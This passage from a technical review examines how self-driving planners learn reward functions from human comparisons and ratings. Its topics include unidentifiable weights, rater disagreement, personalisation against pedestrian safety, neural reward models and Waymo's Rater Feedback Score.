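On an empty road, a planner with the weights in the top row would speed up, and one with the weights in the middle row would slow down. The weights in the bottom row are worse still, because they give a higher reward for driving closer to other cars at a given speed. All three sets of weights would score the same on a prediction test from the same busy road, no matter how many answers it included.

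Sadigh's method of averaging the plausible weights doesn't solve the problem. The answers determine the difference between the two weights but not their sum. Under her uniform prior, a positive sum is as likely as a negative one of the same size, so the average sum is zero. The averaged weights are then (0.3, −0.3), and the car avoids speed on an empty road even if the rater enjoys it.

The full distribution preserves disagreement among the weights that averaging removes. If many answers have fixed the difference at 0.6, about 27% of the weights left in Sadigh's unit ball favour speed and 73% oppose it. A planner that kept all the plausible weights could detect this split when it reached an empty road, and then drive cautiously or request more comparisons.

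Separating the weights requires raters to compare drives that differ in speed but not in clearance. Even then, their answers may be noisy. When two drives on an empty road differ by one unit of speed, the rater with weights (0.8, 0.2) picks the faster one 55% of the time, and the rater with weights (0.3, −0.3) picks it 43% of the time. If both pairs of weights were equally plausible at first, it would typically take about 95 answers to become 95% sure which pair was right.

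Active learning should find such pairs if the simulator can produce them, because the busy-road pairs can't distinguish between these explanations. But the system can only choose from the scenarios the designer provides. If all the drives come from recordings of busy traffic, no choice of questions will show whether people like or dislike speed.

### A feature that the designer left out

A missing feature is harder to detect, because the plausible weights may all agree and still be wrong. Katz and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by adding a feature learned from the rater's own answers:

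r = w_hand · φ_hand + w_net · φ_net

Here φ_hand stands for the four hand-coded features, and φ_net is the output of a small neural network. The network takes the car's position across the road, distance from the other car, heading and speed, and combines them into one number between −1 and 1. Katz and colleagues trained a separate network for each person.

Seventy of each person's 100 answers trained the network, and the other 30 helped select the best of 40 training runs. Everyone then answered the same 75 test questions. The extra feature improved prediction accuracy by 2 to 21% for 14 of the 15 people. It did not help the remaining person, whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best.

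With 75 test questions, a gain of 2% is only one or two answers, so the smallest improvements mean little on their own. But 14 improvements out of 15 would be very unlikely if the additions made no difference. Some of the gain may have come from the hand-coded weights, which Katz and colleagues also adjusted while training the network. Retraining those weights without the extra feature would have separated the two effects.

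This test measured prediction on new drives but didn't test transfer to new situations. In every training and test question, the other car started in the right-hand lane and moved to the middle lane along exactly the same path. The results therefore don't show how the learned feature would behave if that car braked, stayed in its lane or came up from behind.

Katz and colleagues also searched 10,000 drives for the one with the highest reward for each person. With the extra flexible feature, the best drives differed more between people, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided a collision. The exception was the drive chosen for the person whose answers the hand-coded features had predicted best. For that person, the extra feature didn't improve prediction and made the best drive worse.

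The greater variety may reflect real differences in taste, but networks trained on 70 answers would also differ by chance. The participants did not rate the resulting drives, so the study can't distinguish these explanations.

The learned features did not always make sense by themselves. For some people, the network rewarded turning right, and a large weight on the hand-coded heading feature cancelled this out. Together they produced reasonable drives in the training scenario, but there is no guarantee that they cancel out for combinations of speed, position and distance that did not appear in training.

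A learned feature is also limited by its inputs. One participant's network rated being ahead of the other car and being behind it equally, because its only input was the distance between them. When Katz and colleagues added an input for whether the cars were moving apart or closer together, the new network rated being ahead higher. The extra input did not have the same effect for every participant. The designer doesn't have to write a formula for a learned feature, but still has to choose the network's inputs.

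### The same weights in faster or denser traffic

A feature that works well in the training scenarios can mean something different on another road. In Katz and colleagues' simulator, the hand-coded closeness feature depends only on the positions of the two cars. A 20-metre gap therefore gets the same score at 30 km/h as at 130 km/h, though a car needs far more room to stop at the higher speed.

If all the comparisons show town driving, the learned weight on closeness will suit the gaps that people want in town. On a motorway, the same weight could lead the planner to follow much too closely. This would happen because the feature leaves out how the right gap depends on speed, not because the raters answered wrongly or changed their minds. More comparisons in town would reduce the uncertainty in the weight but would not fix this problem.

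The number of other vehicles raises a similar difficulty. Sadigh's comparisons involved one other car, so her closeness feature did not need a rule for combining several cars. A designer who uses the weights on a busy road has to add such a rule.

Adding up the closeness to every car changes the balance between safety and progress. In the lorry example, with a weight of −2 on closeness and −1 on lost time, a closeness of 0.2 lowers the reward as much as 0.4 of lost time. With five cars at that distance, the total closeness is 1.0, which lowers the reward by 2, twice as much as the largest possible loss of time. The planner would then choose almost any delay that moved the car away from ordinary traffic.

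Using only the nearest car avoids this, and *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) gives the distance to the nearest car as an example of a suitable feature. But it ignores whether a second car is almost as close on the other side. The designer can't tell from comparisons involving a single other car which rule matches raters' preferences, so raters would have to judge scenes with several cars.

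### Preferences that change with the traffic

The weights may also depend on what has just happened. Basu and colleagues describe a driver who lets an aggressive car merge in front, becomes frustrated, and then refuses to let the next one in.

To allow for such changes, they give each person two sets of weights, one for each mood or "mode". The mode can change after each short stretch of driving, and the features of that stretch determine how likely each mode is to come next. In the version they tested, the formula is

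P(mode 1 next) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · Φ(ξ)))

where Φ(ξ) lists the feature totals of the stretch just finished and α is another set of weights that the system has to learn. The person's previous mode does not appear in the formula, so in this version a person who was already angry is no more likely to stay angry than a calm person is to become angry.

Suppose the careful and hurried raters from the earlier example are two modes that one person switches between. This person is hurried 20% of the time in calm traffic and 70% of the time after another car cuts in. They would pick the roomier drive A over the faster drive B 57% of the time in calm traffic, but only 38% of the time after being cut off. Weights learned in calm traffic would therefore wrongly favour drive A after a cut-in.

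Separate comparisons are a poor way to learn about such switches. Basu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that pairwise comparisons can recover only a single reward function, not a mixture of two. They therefore link the comparisons. A rater watches an opening clip, chooses between two ways the drive could continue, and then chooses between two continuations of the drive they picked. The system can then learn how events in one clip affect the choice in the next.

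In simulation, the method recovered both sets of weights and the rule for switching between them, even when the simulated raters made mistakes. The tests with these error-prone raters ran for up to 2,000 linked questions. The switching rule took the longest to learn. The method learned a mode's weights faster when the simulated rater was in that mode more often, which would be a drawback if the rare mode were the one that appeared in dangerous traffic.

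Ten people then took part in a user study. Basu and colleagues formed a general estimate from 50 linked questions and used it as the starting point for each participant. Each participant watched an opening clip followed by five possible continuations, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they would like to ride in each car. Two continuations came from that participant's learned weights, two from altered versions of those weights, and one from a much more altered set.

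People rated the drives from the learned weights significantly higher, which supports the learned weights. But the two learned modes were nearly the same. Their average rewards differed by only 6 to 12%, depending on the participant, and people's ratings did not depend significantly on the mode. The study therefore does not support the idea that people need two sets of weights.

This result doesn't show that people's preferences are fixed either. Basu and colleagues suspect that their simulator was not realistic enough to make anyone angry. They also found that most questions went towards learning what legal driving looks like, which left few to separate the two modes. In their simulations, learning the modes of raters who definitely had two took far more than 50 questions, which supports this explanation.

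Even with a reliable estimate of the switch, the designer would have to decide which of a passenger's preferences the car should follow. A passenger who has just been cut off may want the car to close the gap and keep others out, but may be glad ten minutes later that it didn't. The comparisons would record a different preference depending on whether the passenger made them while annoyed or afterwards.

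### The same error on a lane change and at an intersection

The consequences of any error in the weights depend on the situation. In a later chapter of her dissertation, Sadigh calculates how large an error in a learned reward has to be before it can cause a collision. This reward describes the driver of another car, and the self-driving car uses it to predict what that driver will do.

She assumes that the learned reward of any drive differs from its true reward by less than δ. The driver's true favourite could then be any drive whose learned reward is within 2δ of the highest, because the learned reward could be almost δ too high for the top-ranked drive and almost δ too low for another. A program searches the drives in this range for the one that would be worst for the self-driving car.

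With the same learned reward, the program found no violation until δ reached 0.11 when the self-driving car was changing lanes, but it found one at 0.025 when the car was at an intersection. An error about a quarter of the size could therefore lead to a collision when only the road layout and the manoeuvre changed.

Sadigh collected 100 comparisons to estimate the real error and used them to set δ to 0.1. With that bound, the car passes the lane-change test but fails at the intersection, so testing only lane changes would not have revealed the problem.

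The bound of 0.1 is uncertain. Sadigh gives it a confidence level of 0.74, but elsewhere uses the same symbol for the error she is willing to tolerate. Even if 0.74 is the confidence level, which is the more favourable reading, about a quarter of the errors would exceed 0.1. The search looks for the worst case, so it shows that a collision could happen, but not how often one would.

The same reasoning applies when the car plans with the learned reward. If every drive's reward is off by less than δ, the planner's choice can be worse than the truly best drive by up to 2δ. In the original lorry example, staying behind scored −1.1 and overtaking scored −1.2, so an error of just over 0.05 in each score could reverse the choice. If one drive led by 2, the same error would not change the choice. Learned weights should therefore transfer more safely to situations with one clearly best drive than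 to situations where several drives score about the same. But two drives can have nearly equal rewards even when one carries a much higher risk of a crash.

### Training on one kind of road and testing on another

None of the driving studies discussed so far learned a reward on one kind of road and then asked people to judge it on another. Ellis and colleagues changed the setting between training and testing, but they used simulated raters and didn't study driving.

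A proper transfer test would learn the weights from one situation, such as lane changes, and test them in another, such as junctions. It would also test weights learned from comparisons at junctions, to show the best the features could do there, and weights set by hand, to show whether the lane-change comparisons had helped. If the lane-change weights did badly but the junction weights did well, the features would be adequate but the lane-change weights would not have transferred. If both did badly, the designer would need better features or a different kind of reward function.

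The test would also need many answers. If accuracy fell from 80% on familiar roads to 75% on new ones, researchers would need about 550 independent answers from each kind of road before the drop was twice its standard error. Each of Katz and colleagues' participants answered 75 test questions, far too few to detect such a drop for one person. A test of prediction can also miss the one bad drive that a planner chooses, so people would have to watch and rate the planned drives at the junctions too.

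Researchers could run a modest version of the prediction test on the public data from the crowd study. They could train a model only on drives from the urban map and test it on drives from the suburban map, then do the reverse. A large drop in accuracy would be a clear warning against using the weights on real roads, though a good result would not show that they work there.

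## What happens when raters disagree?

Weights learned from several people can fail even on familiar roads, because the people may want different things. Suppose 100 people each choose between staying behind the slow lorry and overtaking it, and 60 choose to stay. Everyone may be close to indifferent, each with a 60% chance of choosing to stay, or 60 people may always want to stay while 40 always want to overtake. The vote is the same, but a car that stays behind will suit everyone fairly well in the first case and annoy 40 people on every trip in the second.

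### Inconsistent raters or different raters?

The simplest way to tell whether a 60/40 split comes from indifferent raters or from two camps with fixed preferences is to ask each person again. Indifferent raters will give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Raters with fixed preferences will always repeat their answer if they make no mistakes, and even if they pick the drive they like less 10% of the time, 82% of their repeated answers will match. Since raters may remember an exact repeat, the second pair should look different but involve the same trade-off.

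Asking each person many questions can also show whether raters are indifferent or split into two camps. After 20 questions about one trade-off, nearly all the indifferent raters will have picked the slower drive between 8 and 16 times, while most members of the two camps will have picked it about 18 times or about 2 times. Asking 2,000 people one question each produces the same number of answers as asking 100 people 20 questions each, but it can't reveal this pattern.

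The crowd study collected hundreds of answers per person, and its median rater matched the group's labels about 84% of the time. The other 16% could be careless mistakes or a lasting difference of opinion. Mistakes would be scattered across all kinds of pairs, while a difference of opinion would show up mostly in pairs that involve one trade-off, such as clearance against lane position.

One person's preferences can also shift, so sorting answers by person won't always separate different preferences. Bıyık gives the example of a usually timid driver who becomes more aggressive when in a hurry. Such a driver might answer consistently within one session but differently the next day. Researchers could therefore repeat questions on several days and record whether the rater was in a hurry.

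### Fitting one reward function to two camps

If the system pools everyone's answers, the choice model turns a 60–40 split into a reward gap of

ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices gives the same reward gap between two drives whether 60% of people choose the slower one or one undecided person picks it 60% of the time. The strength of people's preferences hardly affects this gap. If 60 people rate the slower drive higher by 4 and 40 people rate the faster drive higher by 4, each person follows their own preference about 98% of the time, but the pooled gap is still only 0.39.

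Pooling therefore shrinks the weights on features that people disagree about and doesn't change the others. In the example below, both groups of raters want the same clearance but disagree about speed. The system fits the pooled weights to pairs that differ by one unit of clearance or one unit of speed, but not both.

| | Weight on clearance | Weight on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow camp (60%) | 2 | −3 |
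| Fast camp (40%) | 2 | 3 |
| Pooled answers | 2 | −0.37 |

Everyone in this example cares more about speed than about clearance, but the pooled weights make clearance more than five times as important as speed.

When two drives differ only in speed, a planner with the pooled weights always picks the slower one, so the 40% of votes for the faster drive have no effect on what the car does. A 51–49 split would produce the same behaviour.

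The shrunken weight on speed can also make the planner choose against the majority. Suppose one drive is a unit slower than another but passes 0.3 units closer to other cars. The slow camp prefers the slower drive by 2.4, and about 56% of all the raters' answers favour it. But the pooled reward scores it 0.23 lower than the faster drive, because the weight on speed is too small to make up for the lost clearance, so the planner picks the faster drive.

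Averaging can be dangerous when a system copies behaviour directly. Bıyık describes a car turning left across traffic while a lorry hides an oncoming car. An aggressive driver speeds up and clears the junction in time, while a timid driver brakes hard, and both avoid a crash. Cao and colleagues had earlier found that imitation learning failed when trained on a mixture of the two. Learning from comparisons is less vulnerable, because aggressive and timid raters would both rank a crash last. A pooled reward should also rank it last, provided it has a feature for collisions.

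### Majority labels

Designers can instead label the more popular drive in each pair as correct and train on those labels. This turns a 60–40 split into 100–0, so the weight on speed no longer shrinks. The fitted weight may become far too large, since the labels don't record any disagreement. In the example above, most answers favoured the slower drive that passes closer to other cars, so the majority labels would too. But majority labels remove the minority's preferences from the training data as well as from the planner's choices.

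Majority labels can also contradict each other. Suppose one rater ranks three drives A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No reward function can reproduce all three results, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. The crowd study avoided such cycles by taking its labels from fitted scores. Waymo, a self-driving car company, collects ratings of several acceptable drives per scene, so no single drive has to be labeled the best.

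Disagreements can also be settled by methods other than majority vote, and the choice of method can affect the results. *StyleDrive*, by Hao, Jing and colleagues, labelled nearly 30,000 scenes of real driving as aggressive, normal or conservative. It combined labels from a set of rules and from a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets video and text. A scene counted as aggressive if either method labelled it so, but as conservative only if both did. In the end, 14.6% of scenes were labelled aggressive, 5.5% conservative and 79.8% normal. Some of the gap between aggressive and conservative driving must come from this way of combining labels, though the researchers checked the disagreements by hand before adopting it and reviewed borderline cases afterwards.

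### Learning several reward functions at once

A mixture model assumes that the answers come from a few groups, each with its own weights. The system learns each group's weights and size without knowing which group any answer came from. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, found that this requires a different kind of question, one that asks raters to rank several options.

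Comparisons of separate pairs of drives may not show whether raters disagree or choose at random. Suppose half the raters rank three drives, from best to worst, as fast, medium, slow, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose at random, and collecting more answers would only confirm the split. Asking each rater to rank all three drives would reveal the difference, because the medium drive would never come first with these two groups but would come first a third of the time if raters chose at random.

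A ranking shows how one person compared several drives at one time. Ranking six drives, for example, gives that person's preference for all 15 pairs. Pairwise answers from one known rater could provide similar information, but only if that rater's preferences stayed the same from question to question.

The probability of a ranking under the mixture is

P(ranking) = α₁·P(ranking | w₁) + α₂·P(ranking | w₂) + …

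where α₁ is the share of answers from the first group and w₁ is its weights. Within a group, the model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks a favourite from all six drives, then from the remaining five, and so on, and drives with higher rewards are more likely to go first. With two drives, this is the logistic choice model from earlier.

Myers and colleagues build on a theorem by Zhao and colleagues, which guarantees that enough rankings of K drives can identify up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! groups. The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Six drives are enough for two groups, and eight for six groups. Shorter rankings may also work, since the theorem gives a sufficient length, not a minimum. In one simulation, the method learned five groups from rankings of six drives, although the theorem guarantees only two.

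The researchers tested the method on a simulated lunar lander and on a robot arm that puts a banana on a shelf. In a simulation with 100 pairs of artificial raters, the error of the two-group model fell over 15 rankings, while the typical error of a model with a single reward function stayed about the same.

Twenty-four people then ranked lunar landings. Before each ranking, they saw an instruction to favour either a soft landing or a long flight. One instruction appeared 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the system had no record of which one a person had seen. There are 720 ways to rank six landings, so random guessing gives each ranking a probability of 1 in 720. If the reported scores are natural logarithms, the two-group model typically gave people's actual rankings a probability of about 1 in 370. A model with one reward function gave them about 1 in 3,750, much worse than guessing.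 With the robot arm, where 26 people answered in groups of two, the figures were about 1 in 110 and 1 in 180 respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of a second reward function, because the single-reward model used only the top choice from each six-item ranking. The two lander instructions also set nearly opposite goals. Cautious and hurried drivers want many of the same things, so their preferences would probably be harder to separate.

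The designer also has to choose the number of groups. In a simulation with five true groups, assuming five or seven worked best, and assuming just one was the only choice that did significantly worse. Assuming too many groups therefore seems safer than assuming too few.

Once the system has learned the groups, it can quickly assign a new passenger to one. Suppose 60% of people belong to a group that prefers the slower drive and 40% to a group that prefers the faster one, each by 2 units of reward. If a passenger picks the slower drive twice, the probability that they belong to the slow group rises from 60% to 99%, while picking the faster drive twice raises the probability of the fast group from 40% to 97%.

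The mixture doesn't determine what the car should do when people from both groups ride together. The planner could maximise the average of their rewards, but the length of a weight vector partly reflects how consistently someone answers. So if two passengers had equally strong feelings, the one who answered more consistently would have more influence over the car.

### One reward function per person

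Learning a separate reward function for each person avoids pooling people's judgments, but each function needs its own data. At 100 questions per person, as in Katz and colleagues' study, 10,000 passengers would have to answer a million questions.

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this burden by using driving records and a questionnaire instead of comparisons. Thirty people drove through 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They also answered questions about their background, driving history and usual trips.

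One neural network turns each person's questionnaire answers into a list of numbers (a user embedding). A second network turns stretches of that person's driving into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when they come from the same driver and different when they don't. The system can then estimate a new user's driving style from the questionnaire alone. The planner takes the user embedding as input and receives more reward when its actions match that driver's more closely.

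The researchers trained the planner on 25 of the drivers and reported detailed results for two of those drivers and two new ones. They grouped all the drivers into clusters with similar driving, then checked whether the planner's drives fell into the right driver's cluster. They did on 11 of 12 routes for each familiar driver and on 10 of 12 for each new one. Ten evaluators also rated how closely the planner's drives resembled each person's own. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8.3 out of 10 for the familiar drivers, and 7.8 and 8.0 for the new ones.

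These are good results for new drivers, but two people is a very small sample. Matching a cluster shows only that the planner found the right group of drivers, which a mixture could also do. The evaluators judged how closely the driving styles resembled each other, not whether anyone would enjoy the ride, and people don't always want a car to drive as they do.

### Letting the passenger set the weights

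Passengers could also adjust the weights themselves during the trip. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) let the passenger set the weights for speed, comfort, fuel efficiency and aggressiveness. A separate core reward, which the passenger can't change, penalises collisions, leaving the road, crossing lane boundaries and speeding. During training, the program picks new weights at random for each run, so one planner learns to drive under any combination.

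The settings had clear effects. In a right turn at a T-junction, the car's sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² when only aggressiveness counted, but stayed around 0.9 m/s² when only comfort did. The car drove poorly overall, completing an average of 57% of each route across 540 combinations of settings. Its driving score, which lowers route completion for collisions and other violations, averaged 42 out of 100. No passengers took part, so the study doesn't show whether people could find settings they liked.

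That may be hard, because few people know what kind of drive a comfort setting of 0.4 will produce. Comparisons could provide a starting point, which the passenger could then adjust. Wang and colleagues tried a version of Surmann and colleagues' method, calculating the speed and comfort settings from each person's driving. The resulting drives fell into the right cluster on only three to seven of the 12 routes, perhaps because two numbers can't describe much of a person's driving style.

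Wang and colleagues also let passengers give instructions in ordinary language, such as "I'm late for work". During training, a language model proposed reward weights, a preferred speed and limits on harshness and time to collision for each instruction, and experts reviewed them. The average results varied with the style of the instruction:

| Instruction | Routes completed successfully | Efficiency score | Average gap to the car ahead |
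|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 67.4% | 282 | 26.4 m |
| Neutral | 71.0% | 245 | 27.6 m |
| Conservative | 71.6% | 237 | 30.1 m |

In these tests, a route ended as soon as the car hit something. When the researchers kept the weights fixed and changed only the limits, the success rate was about 71% for both aggressive and conservative instructions, but the driving styles were much more alike. Giving passengers more influence over the car therefore seems to have made it less reliable when they asked for aggressive driving.

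A car could instead offer a few ready-made styles. Hao and colleagues gave four planners each scene's style label as an extra input, and three of them improved. The best planner's overall score rose from 79.3 to 84.1, on a measure whose standards for comfort, progress and time to collision vary with the scene's style. But the same planner scored 83.9 when told to drive conservatively in every scene, so most of the gain didn't depend on matching the style to the scene, although the measure is lenient towards overcautious driving.

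The labels may have helped mainly during training, by letting the planner learn each style separately instead of averaging them. If so, separating conflicting preferences could improve a car's driving even if every passenger got the same style.

### Who should decide how close is too close?

A passenger who chooses a rough ride mostly affects herself, but if she chooses to pass close to a pedestrian, she saves time while the pedestrian bears most of the risk. Raters are usually drivers or people imagining themselves as passengers, so a learned weight on clearance may not reflect the views of the people who most need clearance.

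Adding some pedestrians to the panel won't necessarily help. Suppose 30% of passengers and 95% of pedestrians prefer the drive that leaves more room. If pedestrians make up a tenth of the panel, only 36.5% of the answers favour more room, and a planner trained on the pooled answers passes close. Pedestrians would have to make up about 31% of the panel before most answers favoured more room. The mix of people the researchers recruit would therefore decide how the car behaves, and collecting more answers from the same mix would not change the result.

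Using only pedestrians' judgments would also be a mistake, because a pedestrian gains nothing from the car's progress and might want every car to drive very slowly. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so researchers could ask raters to judge a drive without knowing which person in the scene they would be. This would make them consider both sides, but they might still misjudge the risk.

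Another approach lets passengers personalise the style of driving but not its safety. Surmann and colleagues' core reward works roughly this way, and Hao and colleagues hold every style to the same standards for collisions and staying on the road. The argument for this division is that a pedestrian's safety shouldn't depend on who is in the car. This division also means people who disagree about comfort don't have to settle on one answer.

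The main objection is that style and safety share many features. Following distance affects both how relaxed a passenger feels and how much time the car has to stop. Hao and colleagues treat the acceptable time to collision as a matter of style, because people tolerate different amounts of risk. Their best planner lost 2.6 points out of 100 on the collision measure when set to drive aggressively in every scene, compared with 1.8 when set to drive conservatively. The difference is small, but the measure was supposed to be the same for every style.

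In a starker example from *Drive My Way*, an aggressive instruction raised the average speed of one driver's car from 8.1 to 9.6 m/s in emergency-braking scenarios and shortened the gap ahead from 18.9 to 17.1 metres. The car's driving score fell from 95 to 84, while the scores for the other three drivers fell by only one or two points. At the higher speed, the car would also hit someone with about 40% more kinetic energy.

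Comfort settings can also affect people outside the car. A passenger who dislikes hard braking may choose a setting that makes the car brake gently, but a pedestrian who steps into the road needs it to brake as hard as it can. Surmann and colleagues' fixed core reward can't fully protect the pedestrian, because large enough rewards for comfort or speed could outweigh it.

A better division would give each shared feature a minimum that passengers can't override. They could ask for a following distance longer than the minimum but not shorter, and their comfort settings would not apply in an emergency. Some researchers personalise driving within formal safety rules for this reason. The passenger's own comparisons shouldn't set the minimum, because one person would then again be accepting a risk on behalf of another.

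## How do human judgments train and score neural driving models?

A designer can easily impose a minimum following distance when following distance is a listed feature. Many recent systems replace the list of features with a neural network called a reward model, which takes in a drive and its surroundings and returns one number for how good the drive is. The model can respond to things nobody wrote a formula for, such as a pedestrian who has just fallen off a scooter. But the designer needs far more human judgments to train it, can't see directly how it makes trade-offs, and risks having a planner exploit its mistakes.

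### What changes without a list of weights

In the ten-person study, about 70 answers were enough to fit a short list of weights for simple steering, but the scorer in *DriveReward* (2026) has about a billion parameters. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so no realistic number of answers could determine all those parameters. Designers therefore start with a network that has already learned from images, text or recorded driving, and use the judgments only to adjust it. *DriveReward*, for instance, leaves the image-processing part unchanged and trains only the language layers.

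A neural network is also harder to inspect. An engineer who finds a negative weight on clearance knows at once that something is wrong. A similar fault in a network is spread over many parameters, so the engineer will find it only by testing a drive that happens to reveal it.

The planner's search makes such faults more dangerous. If it generates 100 equally good drives and the reward model scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, the highest-scoring drive will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. The average is about 1.5 with ten drives and 3.2 with 1,000, so a more thorough search makes the winning score less reliable. The errors do no harm here because the drives are equally good, but if the model systematically overrates squeezing past cyclists, the planner will keep choosing drives that do it.

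Fine-tuning, or further training a driving model that already works, can make the problem worse because it trains the model to produce high-scoring drives more often, including overrated ones. Designers usually add a penalty for deviating too far from the original model, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

### From candidate drives to a fine-tuned planner

Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-Drive*, built a system with all the usual stages: candidate drives, labelled pairs, a reward model and fine-tuning.

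They first trained a diffusion model on recorded driving. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until it has an acceleration and a turning rate for every road user at every moment. For each scene, they steered it towards 32 different goals to get 32 varied drives, then paired these up and labelled the better drive in each pair. The reward model R learned from the pairs by minimising

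loss = −log σ( R(chosen) − R(rejected) )

where σ is the logistic curve from the choice model. If R scores the chosen drive 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen drive 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.

Finally, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the diffusion model. The algorithm treats each noise-removal step as an action, gives the reward once the drive is complete, and makes the steps that led to high rewards more likely. They report that in simulated driving on the nuPlan dataset, fine-tuning improved planning and the learned reward worked better than hand-designed rewards.

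A program and GPT-4o, rather than human raters, produced the labels. The program first checked both drives for collisions and for leaving the road. If those checks did not determine which drive was better, GPT-4o, a commercial model that handles text and images, decided. It received a front-camera image, two overhead maps and the planned positions, and could choose either drive or rate them equally good. Huang and colleagues wanted to spare people the work of labelling, though at one point they describe the result as a dataset of human preferences.

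The quality of GPT-4o's judgments is unclear. In the example the paper prints, GPT-4o favoured a drive with more changes of speed and direction because it interpreted these as a response to busy traffic. The printed part of its explanation doesn't identify any vehicle the car was responding to.

The diffusion model also generates the other vehicles' reactions, so the two drives in a pair differ in more than the car's own behaviour. A drive could score well because the model generated other drivers who make room. Fine-tuning might then train the model to generate more accommodating traffic instead of planning better. The improvement in simulated driving suggests that this was not the main effect, but comparisons with fixed traffic rule out this way of exploiting the scorer.

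### Waymo's ratings of rare events

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, for which people supplied the judgments. "End-to-end" means that one model turns camera images into a planned drive, without separate hand-designed stages for detecting objects and predicting their movements.

The dataset has 4,021 segments of real driving, each 20 seconds long, with images from eight cameras. Of these, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The segments fall into 11 groups, including construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and debris or animals on the road. Some come from Waymo's automated driving and some from human drivers.

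To find rare events, the researchers combined hand-written rules with a model that interprets images and text. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search kept 0.1% of the miles, and people then discarded about 70% of those, leaving 0.03%, the figure given in the paper. The challenge page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003%, which looks like an error.

Xu and colleagues describe the raters as trained experts but don't report how many there were or how often two raters agreed about the same drive. We therefore can't estimate how much of a score reflects one person's opinion.

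A rater first watches the whole segment and marks the earliest moment the critical event is visible. A prediction model proposes up to 64 ways the car could drive over the next five seconds, and a program narrows these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Raters then pick three, which should include the best available behaviour and two different, possibly worse ones.

Each of the three drives starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The deductions add up, and raters can take off more when several faults occur together. In every segment, the best drive scored at least 6, which Waymo treats as the minimum for a safe and feasible drive.

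This score is again a weighted sum. The raters decide whether a drive has a fault, but Waymo chose the weights of 2 and 1. Taken literally, the scheme gives 8 points both to a drive with one near miss and to a drive that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. Raters might not consider those drives equally bad if they compared them directly. Comfort also counts for little, since only the braking question covers it.

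The raters also judge with hindsight. They can move through the recording and see where every other road user went, so they know, for example, whether a pedestrian at the kerb stepped out. As in the crowd study, the other road users don't react to the proposed drive.

### Computing the Rater Feedback Score

A model will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated drives. The Rater Feedback Score therefore gives a new drive the score of a rated drive that it resembles. It compares their positions after three and five seconds and allows the following differences:

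| Time | Allowed distance to the side | Allowed distance ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

These limits apply if the rated drive starts at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more. They shrink at lower speeds, to half their size below 1.4 m/s. A new drive within both limits gets the rater's full score, s. Beyond them, the score falls to

s × 0.1^(d − 1)

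where d is the sideways or lengthwise distance divided by its limit, whichever ratio is larger. The program calculates this for all three rated drives, keeps the highest result at each time, averages the two times and raises anything below 4 to 4. Waymo's challenge page words the matching slightly differently, using the closest rated drive instead of the highest result.

The score drops quickly outside the limits. If the rated drive has 10 points, a new drive that is 10% beyond the limit at both times gets 7.9, one that is 20% beyond gets 6.3, and one that is 40% beyond gets the minimum score. At three seconds and normal speed, the score therefore falls from its maximum to its minimum between 1.0 and 1.4 metres to the side.

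Scores can't fall below 4, so they don't show how bad a poor drive is. In one of Waymo's examples, the model turned right when all three rated drives turned left. In another, it drove fast through the space between two rated manoeuvres. Both drives scored 4. A sensible drive unlike any of the rated ones would get the same score as a serious crash. If a model scored 8 everywhere except for a disastrous drive in one scene out of 50, its average would fall by only 0.08.

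The limits can also hide a danger, because a drive that passes a cyclist a metre closer than the one the raters approved still gets full marks. The raters judged the safety of only three drives, and a distance formula uses their judgments to score every other drive.

### Rater scores against distance errors

Researchers more often grade driving models by average distance error, the average gap between the positions a model plans and those in one reference drive, usually the recorded one. If the recorded driver passed an obstacle on the left, passing it safely on the right counts as a large error. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *DriveDPO* that when the car ahead brakes, stopping two metres beyond where the human driver did counts as the same error as stopping two metres short, though the first could cause a crash and the second is usually safe.

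The Rater Feedback Score fixes the problem with obstacles if the raters included a drive around each side. It only partly fixes the problem with braking, because its limits allow the model's drive to be as far ahead of a rated drive as behind it.

Across 19 entries to Waymo's 2025 challenge, Xu and colleagues found only a loose relationship between distance error and rater score. The entry WayNet had one of the lowest distance errors, 2.8, but a lower rater score than most. Another entry, HMVLM, had one of the highest rater scores but a larger distance error than many others. The ranking therefore depends on the measure used, though these results don't show which ranking is right.

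To check that, Waymo's researchers replayed scenes in a simulator where other vehicles react to the car. According to the supplement to *WOD-E2E*, the drive with the best rater score was also the best by a set of simulator measures, such as collisions, leaving the road and progress, 82% of the time. For distance error, the figure was 51%. This is good evidence for the raters' judgments. But the simulated car apparently followed drives that the raters had scored, so the test provides little evidence about the formula that extends those scores to new drives.

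### Using the score as a training reward

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) won the 2025 challenge with *Poutine*, a three-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. They first trained it to predict recorded drives, using 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare events from Waymo's data, and then trained it directly on the rater score.
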